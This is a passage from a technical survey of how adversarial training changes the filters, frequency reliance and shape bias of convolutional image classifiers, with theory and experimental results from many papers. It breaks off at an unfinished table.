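Robust networks seem to decide mainly by shape, although the labels suggest that they attend to surfaces. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the cat in elephant skin, the robust networks went by shape about 67% of the time and the standard ones about 25%, counting only images that a network assigned to one of the two correct classes. Chen and colleagues then removed one kind of information at a time. They shuffled square patches of photographs to destroy shapes, or reduced objects to silhouettes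 to remove textures. The table gives accuracy as standard → robust, on images that both networks had labelled correctly in their original form.

| Architecture | Shuffled patches | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 34.59% → 16.92% | 7.72% → 9.30% |
| GoogLeNet | 49.74% → 31.15% | 10.17% → 24.12% |
| ResNet-50 | 58.04% → 34.46% | 3.95% → 22.30% |

Shuffling lowered the robust networks' accuracy more than the standard networks' in all three architectures. The robust networks were clearly better on silhouettes in only two architectures, and even there they recognised less than a quarter of the images. The robust GoogLeNet did slightly worse than the standard one on photographs with randomly altered textures (12.54% compared with 13.74%), although Chen and colleagues write that robust networks did better on every kind of image without normal textures.

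A network can have more texture detectors and still classify images by shape if those detectors also help it recognise shapes. Chen and colleagues tested this by switching off one channel at a time and counting how many shape and texture decisions changed. In the standard AlexNet, switching off a texture-detecting channel changed almost twice as many texture decisions as shape decisions. In the robust AlexNet, the two numbers were about equal, so the researchers conclude that channels in robust networks are generalists with no strong preference for either.

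These counts are not adjusted for how many decisions of each kind the networks made. The standard AlexNet made about 2.8 texture decisions for every shape decision, so a unit that mattered equally to both would have changed 2.8 times as many texture decisions. Its texture units changed a larger share of its shape decisions than of its texture decisions. The robust network made nearly twice as many shape decisions as texture decisions, so equal counts mean that a larger share of its texture decisions changed. The counts do support the conclusion that units labelled "texture" contribute to recognising shapes in both networks.

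This may be because Network Dissection has no category for a single line or an outline, so it may label a unit that detects vertical edges "striped" and count it as a texture detector. Chen and colleagues recommend adding such categories.

Training without attacks can also shift the labels. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs with randomly altered textures classified images by shape 81% of the time. It too had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object and part detectors than the standard network.

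### Photographs without their coarse or fine detail

Researchers can test whether a network needs fine detail by removing that detail from the images. Wang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part. They arranged the Fourier coefficients of each 32×32 image with the lowest frequency in the centre, then assigned those within a radius $r$ of the centre to the low part and the rest to the high part. The low part contains about 5% of the coefficients at $r=4$ and nearly 80% at $r=16$.

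The eight test images mentioned earlier, which a standard network could label from the high part but not from the low part, were split at $r=12$. The researchers chose them as illustrations, so they show that such cases exist but not that they are common. The researchers found far fewer such cases when they split images using singular value decomposition, a standard noise-removal method. They take this as a sign that the network was using more than random noise.

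In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues measured how much a network can learn from each part. They trained networks on only the low or only the high part and tested them on ordinary images, where guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Radius $r$ | Trained on low part | Trained on high part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.67% | 20.02% |
| 8 | 71.54% | 9.20% |
| 12 | 75.16% | 9.97% |
| 16 | 77.14% | 12.81% |

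The networks in the last column correctly labelled at least 93% of the high-frequency images they had trained on. Fine detail was therefore enough to tell the training images apart, but what these networks learned from it was nearly useless on ordinary test images. The detail may still carry general information, because the test images also contained coarse patterns that these networks had never encountered and that may have disrupted their predictions. Kong and colleagues recount that Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained networks on ImageNet images with only high frequencies left, which were too faint for people to see, and that these networks still reached non-trivial accuracy.

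People need less image detail than networks trained on sharp photographs. *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency* compared how well people and networks sorted blurred photographs into ten categories. Blur that left human accuracy largely intact made a network trained on sharp images markedly less accurate. At the strongest blur, that network did very poorly, while people remained fairly accurate. A network trained on a mixture of blurred and sharp images beat people at the strongest blur by about 10%. Convolutional networks can therefore recognise objects from coarse structure, but ordinary training images do little to make them rely on it alone.

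Adversarial training reduces this dependence on fine detail. Wang and colleagues found that a robust ResNet-18 responded little to the high-frequency part of an image at $r=12$ and $r=16$, but responded to it more than the standard network did at $r=4$. At that small radius, the high-frequency part includes all the middle frequencies, so the robust network relied little on the finest detail but still used more than the coarsest patterns.

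Removing a band of frequencies from an image makes it unlike anything in training, so the results are hard to interpret. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, avoided this problem by combining the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of another from a different class. They varied the frequency at which the two images met. The reversal frequency is the point at which a network is equally likely to assign either image's class, and a lower one means that the network relies more on low frequencies. All seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in their comparison had lower reversal frequencies than standard networks. So did networks trained to withstand blur, noise and other common distortions, which again means that this reliance is not unique to adversarial training.

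### Which frequencies carry an attack

An attack can change an image only by a limited amount and concentrates its changes where they do the most damage, so the frequencies it alters indicate what a network is sensitive to. Published descriptions of these frequencies conflict. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a work in progress, reports that attacks mainly alter middle and high frequencies. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) reports that clean and attacked images differ mainly at low frequencies.

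Some of the conflict may come from how studies measure the change an attack makes to an image. Wang, Yang and colleagues divided the change in each frequency coefficient by its value in the clean image. Photographs have large coefficients at low frequencies and small ones at high frequencies. If the clean values are 10 and 0.1, adding 0.05 to each changes the low-frequency coefficient by 0.5% and the high-frequency one by 50%. Yin and colleagues found that attacks on a standard network were spread evenly over the frequencies, so they are "high-frequency" only relative to photographs.

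A proof in the 2020 paper does not resolve the question either. It shows that the sum of the absolute pixel changes must be at least as large as the change in the zero-frequency coefficient, and the researchers infer that attacking low frequencies takes larger pixel changes. But the same inequality holds for every other coefficient, so it gives an attacker no reason to prefer high frequencies.

Their test of what networks use is more informative. It removes one frequency $i$ from an image and records how far the score of a class falls:

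$$O_i=f_c(x)-f_c(x_{\text{without }i}).$$

The lowest frequency mattered most to all the CIFAR-10 ResNets tested, standard or robust. Middle and high frequencies also mattered to the standard network, but their scores were close to zero in the robust ones. The comparison between standard and robust networks is more reliable than the comparison between frequencies. Low frequencies are stronger in photographs, but every network received the same images, so this affected them all alike.

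The most direct evidence comes from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*. They measured which frequencies of an attack fool the network, regardless of how much the attack changes each frequency. In one test, they passed clean and attacked images through a filter that let only low frequencies through, then gradually widened it to include higher frequencies. For standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy was at first almost the same on both kinds of image. As the filter widened, accuracy kept rising on clean images, but on attacked images it peaked at about 40% and then fell to zero. For robust versions of ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10, the accuracy gap between clean and attacked images already appeared at low and middle frequencies, and there was no sudden drop later.

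Another test swapped frequency bands between a clean image and its attacked copy. The attacked copy's middle and high frequencies caused most of the damage to a standard ResNet-18, while its low and middle frequencies caused most of the damage to a robust one. Since attacks exploit whatever the network responds to, this result fits other evidence that robust networks depend less on fine detail.

For each of 17 CIFAR-10 networks, Li and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that would make the network assign an image to a given wrong class. They then found the frequency below which half of the perturbation's power lay. This frequency was lower for all the robust networks than for the standard ones, and the lower it was, the larger the perturbation an attacker needed.

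### Why "high-frequency" does not mean "non-robust"

Together these tests show that standard training uses fine detail that helps predict the label and that people barely notice. Being fine detail is a different property from being a non-robust feature, which is a pattern that predicts the label but that a small perturbation can reverse (the next section gives the formal account). Two simple patterns show the difference under the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.031 per pixel.

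- Stripes one pixel wide that alternate between brightness 0.2 and 0.8 have the highest possible frequency. An attacker can reduce their contrast only from 0.6 to about 0.54.
- An image whose left half is brighter than its right by 0.02 has a coarse pattern. An attacker can darken the left and brighten the right, which leaves the right half brighter by about 0.04.

The fine pattern is robust, unlike the coarse one, because robustness depends on how strong a pattern is relative to the perturbation budget. Fine detail in photographs tends to be faint, so it is often, but not always, non-robust.

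Real networks show the same thing. The standard network that Yin and colleagues tested was vulnerable at every frequency except perhaps the very lowest, so they caution that removing high frequencies from the input does not make a network robust. Chen, Yang and colleagues are more optimistic and recommend such filtering for convolutional networks. Their evidence is the rise to 40% accuracy, but their attacks did not take the filter into account, and an attacker who knew about it could use the frequencies that remain. In standard vision transformers, moreover, low and middle frequencies carried the attack, as they did in the robust convolutional networks, and yet accuracy under attack was zero. The frequency of a successful attack therefore does not reveal whether a network is robust. (The study did not include adversarially trained transformers.)

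*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) summarizes earlier tests in which adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low-frequency noise, while standard networks were most sensitive to noise at higher frequencies.

Whether robust networks can be described as "low-frequency" depends on the test. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, added noise to greyscale photographs in one frequency band at a time and measured how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. People were sensitive to noise in a band one octave wide (its upper frequency is twice its lower one). The 76 networks tested were sensitive in bands 2.3 to 6 octaves wide. Stronger adversarial training widened the band, which a simple shift towards low frequencies would not do.

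Part of this widening may come from a general loss of accuracy. The researchers had reduced the photographs to 20% of their contrast, and robust networks are less accurate even on normal images. A network whose accuracy is already close to 50% needs little noise in any band to fall below that level, so it will seem sensitive to a wide range of frequencies. Subramanian and colleagues also note that adding noise to a band and removing the band give different results in people, but they regard their findings as broadly consistent with those of Li and colleagues because the networks' bands were centred on low frequencies.

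Robustness can correlate with the use of certain frequencies without being caused by it. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to imitate human brain activity. The robustness of these networks correlated almost perfectly with their reliance on a middle band of spatial frequencies (ρ = 0.98). But training other networks to favour that band did not make them more robust, and training them to favour low frequencies helped only modestly.

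## Theory: why adversarial training would change filters

Most of the theory starts with linear classifiers, for which the effect of adversarial training on the weights can be worked out exactly. The results explain much of what happens in first layers but very little in deep ones.

### The worst attack on a linear classifier

A linear classifier gives an image $x$ the score $w\cdot x+b$, with one weight per pixel value, and predicts class +1 or −1 from the sign. If $y$ is the true class, the margin $y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive when the prediction is correct. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\,w\cdot\delta$, and the attacker makes this as negative as the budget allows:

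$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}y\,w\cdot\delta=-\epsilon\|w\|_*,\qquad\|w\|_*=\max_{\|u\|\le1}w\cdot u.$$

The quantity $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm of the weights, and it depends on the threat model:

- An ℓ∞ attacker moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight, so the margin falls by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights (their ℓ1 norm).
- An ℓ2 attacker moves the image directly against $w$, so the margin falls by $\epsilon$ times the Euclidean length of $w$ (its ℓ2 norm).
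- An ℓ1 attacker spends the whole budget on the pixel with the largest weight, so the margin falls by $\epsilon$ times that weight.

Adversarial training of a linear classifier is ordinary training with every margin reduced by $\epsilon\|w\|_*$. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, contrast this with weight decay, which adds the norm to the loss as a separate term. Because adversarial training applies the penalty inside the loss, its effect can fade once the margins are large. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen this as an advantage, but Galloway and colleagues found that when the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is large, the margins stay small and the penalty never disappears.

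The ℓ1 norm favours few non-zero weights. Let $\mu_i$ be the average of $y\,x_i$, which measures how strongly pixel $i$ indicates the class. Moving the pixel's weight away from zero, in the direction of $\mu_i$'s sign, increases the average margin at the rate $|\mu_i|$ and the ℓ∞ penalty at the rate $\epsilon$. If $|\mu_i|$ is below $\epsilon$, the penalty grows faster than the margin, so the weight is better left at zero. Under an ℓ2 attack the penalty grows at the rate $\epsilon|w_i|/\|w\|_2$, which is zero when $w_i$ is zero, so even a pixel that weakly indicates the class gets a small weight.

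Galloway and colleagues saw the first effect when they used FGSM with a budget of 0.25 to train a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Only a few non-zero weights remained, regardless of the starting weights. The classifier was about 96% accurate on clean images and 71% under FGSM, but changing a small number of pixels at the positions of its extreme weights reduced its accuracy to chance.

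### From pixel weights to filters

The same calculation applies to the output of a single first-layer filter at one position, because that output is linear in the pixels under the filter. The table gives the largest change an attacker can cause in the output of each of the three example filters from the first section.

| Filter | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon/3$ | $\epsilon/9$ |
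| Single central weight | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |
| Checkerboard | $9\epsilon$ | $3\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |

All three filters respond equally to a uniformly grey patch. Against ℓ∞ attacks, the single weight is as safe as the blur, so it is the better choice if the central pixel is even slightly more informative than its neighbours. The blur is three times safer against ℓ2 attacks and nine times safer against ℓ1 attacks. This fits what Maini and colleagues found, which is that only their ℓ∞-trained MNIST network had single-weight filters.

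The linear argument explains why concentrating a filter on one pixel does not make it more vulnerable to an ℓ∞ attack. It does not explain the thresholds in that network, because a linear classifier has no ReLU. The ReLU makes the concentrated filter useful by allowing the network to ignore small changes to black pixels.

For ℓ2 attacks, the penalty can also favor smooth filters. A suitably scaled Fourier transform preserves Euclidean length, so the ℓ2 penalty on a unit of weight is the same at every frequency. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies. If the differences between classes are also larger there, weight at low frequencies adds more to the margin for the same penalty. Standard training doesn't favor large differences in this way, because it can amplify a faint pattern without limit.

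### A coarse feature and a fine one

A small example shows how much the two kinds of training can differ. Suppose an image contains two independent, normally distributed features at right angles to each other. The coarse one averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The fine one averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The fine feature is ten times fainter but twice as reliable, because its class means are two standard deviations from zero and the coarse feature's are only one.

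The most accurate linear classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, so the weights are $1/1=1$ for the coarse feature and $0.1/0.0025=40$ for the fine one. The average margin is $1+4=5$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, so the accuracy is $\Phi(5/2.24)\approx98.7\%$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.2 lowers the margin by $0.2\sqrt{1^2+40^2}\approx8.0$. The average margin becomes −3.0, and accuracy drops to about 9%, far below chance.

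| Weights, coarse : fine | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 40 (standard solution) | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Fine feature alone | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Coarse feature alone | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| 1 : 0.57 (best under attack) | 85.5% | 79.6% |

The weights in the last row have the form

$$w_i\propto\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2+c},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the feature's standard deviation and $c$ is the same for both features, here about 0.21. The attack thus has the same effect on the weights as extra noise of equal strength in every direction. It raises the coarse feature's variance by a fifth and the fine feature's 85-fold. If the two features were single pixels and the attack were ℓ∞ with the same budget, the best weight for the fine feature would be exactly zero.

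A first-layer filter built from these two patterns would be almost entirely fine detail after standard training and mostly coarse after adversarial training. This matches the smoother edge detectors that Chen and colleagues found in ImageNet networks trained against ℓ2 attacks. The single-pixel colour sums in the survey's CIFAR networks match the ℓ1 penalty of ℓ∞ attacks. But these networks differ in more than the norm, so the match is only suggestive.

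The fine feature loses its weight because it is faint relative to the budget, whatever its spatial frequency.

### Non-robust features

The example is a small case of a more general account. Treat a feature as a number $f(x)$ computed from the image. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]>0$. A useful feature is non-robust if the attack removes or reverses this agreement:

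$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\le0.$$

For the coarse and fine features, the worst-case averages are $1-0.2=0.8$ and $0.1-0.2=-0.1$, so only the fine one is non-robust.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) proved that some data force a choice between the two kinds of feature. In the paper's model, one strong feature equals the label $y$ with probability $p$, for instance 95%, and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, and each is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. A weak feature is almost useless alone, but the sign of their average matches the label more than 99% of the time if $\eta\ge3/\sqrt d$. An ℓ∞ attack with $\epsilon=2\eta$ moves the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$.

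Any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ then has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

(here $\delta$ is the clean error). With $p=0.95$ this is $19\delta$, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy.

The reason is that attacked images look like certain clean ones. After the attack, the weak features of an image from class −1 have exactly the distribution of class +1, and only the strong feature still indicates −1. A classifier that relies on the strong feature to label these images correctly will mislabel clean images of class +1 whose strong feature is wrong. The strong feature is right in 95% of attacked images and wrong in 5% of clean ones, which gives the factor of 19. More training data cannot remove this conflict, because it comes from the distribution itself.

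Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, in this model, a linear classifier trained on clean data has over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, whereas adversarial training brings both accuracies to $p$. They found similarly that, in linear classifiers for MNIST, standard training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier.

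*Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) credits Ilyas and colleagues with proposing that real datasets contain robust and non-robust features. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021) notes disagreement over how well the toy model represents such data. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the two kinds of features are entangled in trained networks, because non-robust features respond to patterns tied to those that robust features detect. If so, adversarial training might have to alter a filter instead of removing it. The theoretical paper *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) attributes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in its models entirely to non-robust features, but leaves open how to identify the useful ones and what could replace them without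 losing accuracy.

This account implies that filters tuned to faint patterns should weaken or disappear. In the toy model, the classifier goes from using $d$ features to using one, which resembles the collapse of the first layer in the robust MNIST networks. The account doesn't explain why deep filters would become more diverse.

### What convolution itself prefers

When many weight settings fit the training data perfectly, standard training also tends towards one particular kind, an effect known as implicit bias. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) connects this bias to robustness. It starts from an older result that, for data a linear classifier can separate perfectly, the most robust linear classifier is the one with the smallest dual norm among those that give every training image a margin of at least 1. Gradient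 descent on a plain linear classifier converges to the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm, so even without adversarial training it reaches the greatest possible robustness to ℓ2 attacks on the training images.

Convolution changes which solution gradient descent converges to. For a two-layer convolutional network without ReLU, it is the one with the smallest sum of absolute Fourier coefficients. Such a network relies on few frequencies and is maximally robust to attacks whose change at each frequency is limited. The sum weights low and high frequencies equally, so convolution alone does not favor smooth filters.

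This bias also works against robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. A weight pattern with a single frequency is a wave that covers the whole image, so its sum of absolute weights is nearly the largest possible for its Euclidean length. A pattern with only one nonzero weight has the smallest possible sum but uses every frequency equally. ℓ∞ training therefore has to move a linear convolutional network away from the solution that standard training would reach.

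The proof assumes one-dimensional images that wrap around at the edges, and filters as wide as the image, whereas a 3×3 filter is too small to isolate one frequency. On real CIFAR-10 networks, Faghri and colleagues found that low-frequency attacks on a standard model needed a budget of 50/255 per Fourier coefficient to succeed, while high-frequency attacks worked at 8/255. The theorem has no such asymmetry, so something else must cause it, perhaps the images or the parts of the network that the theorem leaves out.

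### Feature purification

The non-robust features account suggests that adversarial training discards some features and keeps others. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue instead that adversarial training keeps most features and cleans each of them. They prove this for a two-layer ReLU network on artificial data.

Each artificial image is a combination of patterns from a dictionary of $d$ patterns, all at right angles, plus noise. Only about $k$ patterns appear in any one image, with $k$ smaller than $\sqrt d$, and the label is the sign of a weighted sum of their strengths. After standard training, many hidden units have weights of roughly the form

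$$w\approx M_j+\frac kd\sum_{j'\ne j}w^\star_{j'}M_{j'},$$

where $M_j$ is one dictionary pattern and the $w^\star_{j'}$ are the label's weights for the others. The first term is a pure feature. The second, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, contains a trace of every other pattern.

If $d=10{,}000$, $k=50$, and the constants that the theorem leaves open are 1, each trace is 0.005 and the mixture has length 0.5. A clean image of length 1 contains few of the patterns, so the mixture's response to it is only about 0.005. A perturbation aligned with the mixture produces a response of 0.5 times its length, so a perturbation of length 0.01 produces about the same response as the whole clean image. Such perturbations don't occur in the training data, so standard training does not penalize the mixture.

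The mixture builds up because gradient descent adds to each unit whatever correlates with the label on average, and the weighted sum of all patterns always correlates with it. According to the theorems, the trained network classifies almost all clean images correctly but misclassifies almost all attacked images, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training then removes the mixtures while changing the weights very little, and the network becomes robust to any attack of the same size.

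The ReLU is essential for this because, with a suitable bias, it lets each unit ignore weak responses, so an attacker cannot combine tiny changes across all 10,000 patterns. A linear classifier in this model fails against ℓ2 perturbations of about $1/\sqrt d=0.01$, whereas a thresholded network can withstand perturbations approaching $1/\sqrt k\approx0.14$. If the dictionary patterns were single pixels, the purified units would be thresholding filters like those on MNIST.

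For filters, purification implies that robust filters should look like less noisy versions of the standard ones. Allen-Zhu and Li show such pairs for the first layer of AlexNet on CIFAR-10, and the noisier edge detectors that Chen and colleagues saw in standard ImageNet networks also fit. A first layer that loses its colours, or 29 of its 32 filters, does not. Purification could also contribute to the higher orthogonality of deep layers. In the numerical example, the shared mixture gives two units with different main patterns a cosine of about 0.2, and removing it would put them at right angles. (Under the theorem's assumptions this effect vanishes as $d$ grows.)

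The evidence from deeper layers is less direct. Allen-Zhu and Li fixed the early layers of a ResNet-34 at robust weights, trained the rest on clean images, then continued with adversarial training. They report that most units changed only slightly in this last stage. That is partly because they stopped as soon as accuracy matched that of an earlier adversarially trained network, since further training might have changed the units too much.

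### Adversarial training as a penalty on gradients

Recent theory extends the dual-norm argument to networks with a ReLU. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, study a version of adversarial training that adds two penalties to the ordinary loss: weight decay, and a term for how far an attack can move the network's output at each training image. They call this term total variation, but it refers to the network's output, unlike the total variation of a filter's weights. As the budget $\epsilon$ shrinks, it approaches

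$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\|\nabla f(x)\|_*\big],$$

the average dual norm of the network's gradient with respect to the image. For a linear classifier the gradient is $w$, and the formula reduces to the dual norm derived above.

Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks as the training set and the network grow and both penalties shrink at matching rates. Training then selects, from the classifiers with the lowest possible clean loss, one that minimises a combination of the gradient penalty and a measure of the weights needed to represent it. Because the attack budget shrinks to zero, robustness only affects the choice among these classifiers. The result therefore doesn't conflict with that of Tsipras and colleagues, whose attack is large enough to force a loss of accuracy.

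For ℓ∞ attacks, the penalty favours gradients that are large at only a few pixels. In experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training produced such gradients, even at small budgets that hardly affected clean accuracy, but ℓ2 training and weight decay did not. MNIST filters trained against different norms show a similar contrast, although the CIFAR-10 result concerns the whole network's gradient rather than its filters.

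### Why the argument stops at the first layer

A penalty on the gradient only loosely constrains any particular deep filter, because the gradient combines the weights of all layers. If the checkerboard filter feeds directly into the box blur, their effects on the finest diagonal pattern cancel, and the pattern passes at its original strength. The checkerboard then gives an attacker no advantage at that frequency, even though it looks rough.

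The dual norm also requires a known perturbation budget, which only the input has. An attack with budget $\epsilon$ can change a first-layer output by up to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the filterbank's absolute weights, so each channel has its own limit. Neighbouring positions and different channels depend on the same pixels, so the attacker cannot change them independently. By the second layer, the set of possible perturbations is no longer an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball, and its shape changes as the earlier layers train.

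A ReLU network is linear only as long as no unit switches on or off, and a perturbation of the size used in training may switch many of them. If it does, the gradient at the clean image no longer describes how the network responds to the perturbed image.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, robustness depended heavily on the later layers. When they fixed all the earlier layers at robust weights and trained the rest on clean images, robust accuracy was 0%.

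### Idle filters and capacity

Gavrikov and Keuper's capacity explanation directly addresses deep layers. They suggest that ordinary training leaves part of a large network degenerate, and that adversarial training uses this part because the task is harder. They also speculate that degenerate filters belong to redundant subnetworks that attacks activate. This second idea could apply to filters that repeat one another or resemble random weights, but it fits near-zero filters less well because they pass on almost nothing.

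The adversarial task seems to need more capacity, since very small MNIST networks collapse under PGD training. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, a ReLU network can be robust, but no polynomial of fixed degree does much better than guessing under attack, even when a linear classifier can separate the clean data perfectly. The survey's standard networks also had better filters on harder datasets overall, though not on every measure, which fits the idea that harder tasks leave less of a network idle.

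First layers contradict the idea that adversarial training simply uses up spare capacity. Galloway and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network with 64 output channels in its first layer and found that PGD training, like weight decay, tended to leave many of that layer's filters idle. The effect was even more extreme in the robust MNIST networks. If spare capacity were the whole explanation, adversarial training should have put these filters to use. The dual-norm penalty may explain why it didn't, because every nonzero first-layer weight exposes the network to the attacker, and the network is therefore safer when filters that contribute little are set to zero. The capacity explanation is plausible only for deeper layers.

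Even there, the survey offers a competing explanation, that the difference is a side effect of using networks far too large for CIFAR. Widening an ImageNet network until standard training leaves many filters idle would help distinguish between the two explanations. If adversarial training then made the deep filters much more diverse, as it does on CIFAR, network size would better explain the small difference on ImageNet. If the difference stayed small, the difficulty of the dataset would be the better explanation.

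## Experiments that change the filters directly

Comparisons of trained networks show that filters and robustness change together, but not whether the filters help cause the robustness. Researchers can test this by giving a network some feature of robust filters without adversarial training and then attacking it. Mądry and colleagues tried this with hand-built MNIST networks, but PGD fooled them on every image. Later experiments on photographs had more success, but mostly against attacks much weaker than the usual ones.

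### Smoothing the first layer after training

Wang and colleagues took the standard and robust CIFAR-10 networks whose first layers they had compared and smoothed the filters in that layer without retraining. Their rule adds to each weight a multiple $\rho$ of the sum of its eight neighbours:

$$w_{i,j}\leftarrow w_{i,j}+\rho\sum_{(h,k)\in\mathcal N(i,j)}w_{h,k}.$$

At the edge of the grid, copies of the border weights take the place of the missing neighbours.

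A short calculation shows how drastic the rule is. Any 3×3 filter is a sum of nine patterns, each the product of a vertical and a horizontal profile. There are three profiles: uniform $(1,1,1)$, slope $(1,0,-1)$ and ripple $(1,-2,1)$. The rule multiplies each pattern by

$$1-\rho+\rho\,a\,b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are 3 for a uniform profile, 2 for a slope and 0 for a ripple. At full strength, $\rho=1$, the uniform pattern grows ninefold and the five patterns that contain a ripple vanish. The three example filters from the first section (box blur, single central weight and checkerboard) all turn into the same grid of nine ones.

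The table gives accuracy in per cent. Budgets are ℓ∞ on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.03 is about 8/255.

| Network | $\rho$ | Clean | FGSM, 0.03 | FGSM, 0.09 | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.06 | PGD, 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 85.6 | 10.7 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Standard | 0.1 | 81.5 | 14.9 | 7.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Standard | 0.25 | 74.3 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard | 0.5 | 67.4 | 17.0 | 8.3 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
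| Standard | 1 | 63.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Robust | 0 | 70.7 | 43.5 | 13.7 | 40.3 | 13.8 | 3.8 |
| Robust | 0.1 | 69.1 | 41.2 | 10.9 | 37.9 | 13.0 | 4.7 |
| Robust | 0.25 | 66.7 | 38.5 | 9.7 | 35.2 | 11.6 | 4.0 |
| Robust | 0.5 | 65.3 | 36.5 | 10.6 | 33.4 | 12.1 | 6.2 |
| Robust | 1 | 63.8 | 35.6 | 18.6 | 33.7 | 17.5 | 13.1 |

Full smoothing raised the standard network's PGD accuracy at 0.03 from 0.3% to 8.6%, far short of the 40.3% from adversarial training, and lowered its clean accuracy by 22.5 points. Wang and colleagues emphasise that, at 0.09, the smoothed standard network did better under PGD than the unsmoothed robust one (7.8% against 3.8%), but both did worse than guessing, which gives 10%. Under FGSM, the robust network was still slightly ahead (13.7% against 12.7%).

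Even the small gain under PGD may be partly an artefact. The rule doesn't rescale the filters afterwards, so their response to a uniform patch grows ninefold. A larger first-layer output tends to produce larger class scores, which Croce and Hein showed can stall PGD. Consistent with this, tripling the budget from 0.03 to 0.09 lowered the smoothed network's accuracy by only 0.8 points. Rescaling the filters or using an attack without gradients would test this explanation.

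After full smoothing, the two networks have almost the same clean accuracy and no ripple pattern left in their first layers, yet PGD accuracy at 0.03 is 33.7% for the robust network and 8.6% for the other. Most of the robust network's advantage must therefore come from something other than the smoothness of its first-layer filters. Full smoothing also lowered its clean accuracy by only 6.9 points, which suggests that it had relied much less on the ripple patterns. Wang and colleagues conclude that robust networks tend to have smooth filters, but that networks with smooth filters are not always robust.

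Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization*, tried the smoothing on a ResNet-9 and found that it lowered clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.6% and accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 1/255 from 37.5% to 29.2%. They wrote to Wang and colleagues about the discrepancy and received no reply.

The two results may not conflict, because Lukasik and colleagues used a perturbation budget about an eighth of the smallest one in the original experiment. Smoothing lowers clean accuracy, and under a weak attack that loss can outweigh any protection it provides. Full smoothing likewise lowered the PGD accuracy of the robust network in the table at 0.03 and raised it at 0.09.

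### Penalising high frequencies during training

In the smoothing experiment, the later layers could not adapt to the new filters. Lukasik and colleagues avoided this by influencing the filters throughout training. They had compared standard and adversarial training of EfficientNet-B0, a compact network, on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training shifted the first layers' filters towards low frequencies in the early epochs, while deeper layers showed no clear difference. The researchers wanted to produce the same shift without attacks.

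Their method writes each filter as a sum of cosine patterns (the discrete cosine transform). For 3×3 filters, these are the same nine patterns that Wang and colleagues' rule rescales. The training loss becomes

$$L+\lambda\sum_{C}R(C),$$

where $C$ holds the coefficients of the patterns in one layer and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty $R$ grows with the coefficients of the highest frequencies. It also grows if the coefficient of the uniform pattern is smaller than those of the next-lowest frequencies. By default, the sum covers only the first third of the network's layers.

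The table compares ordinary and penalised networks on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, averaged over five training runs.

| Architecture | Clean accuracy | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
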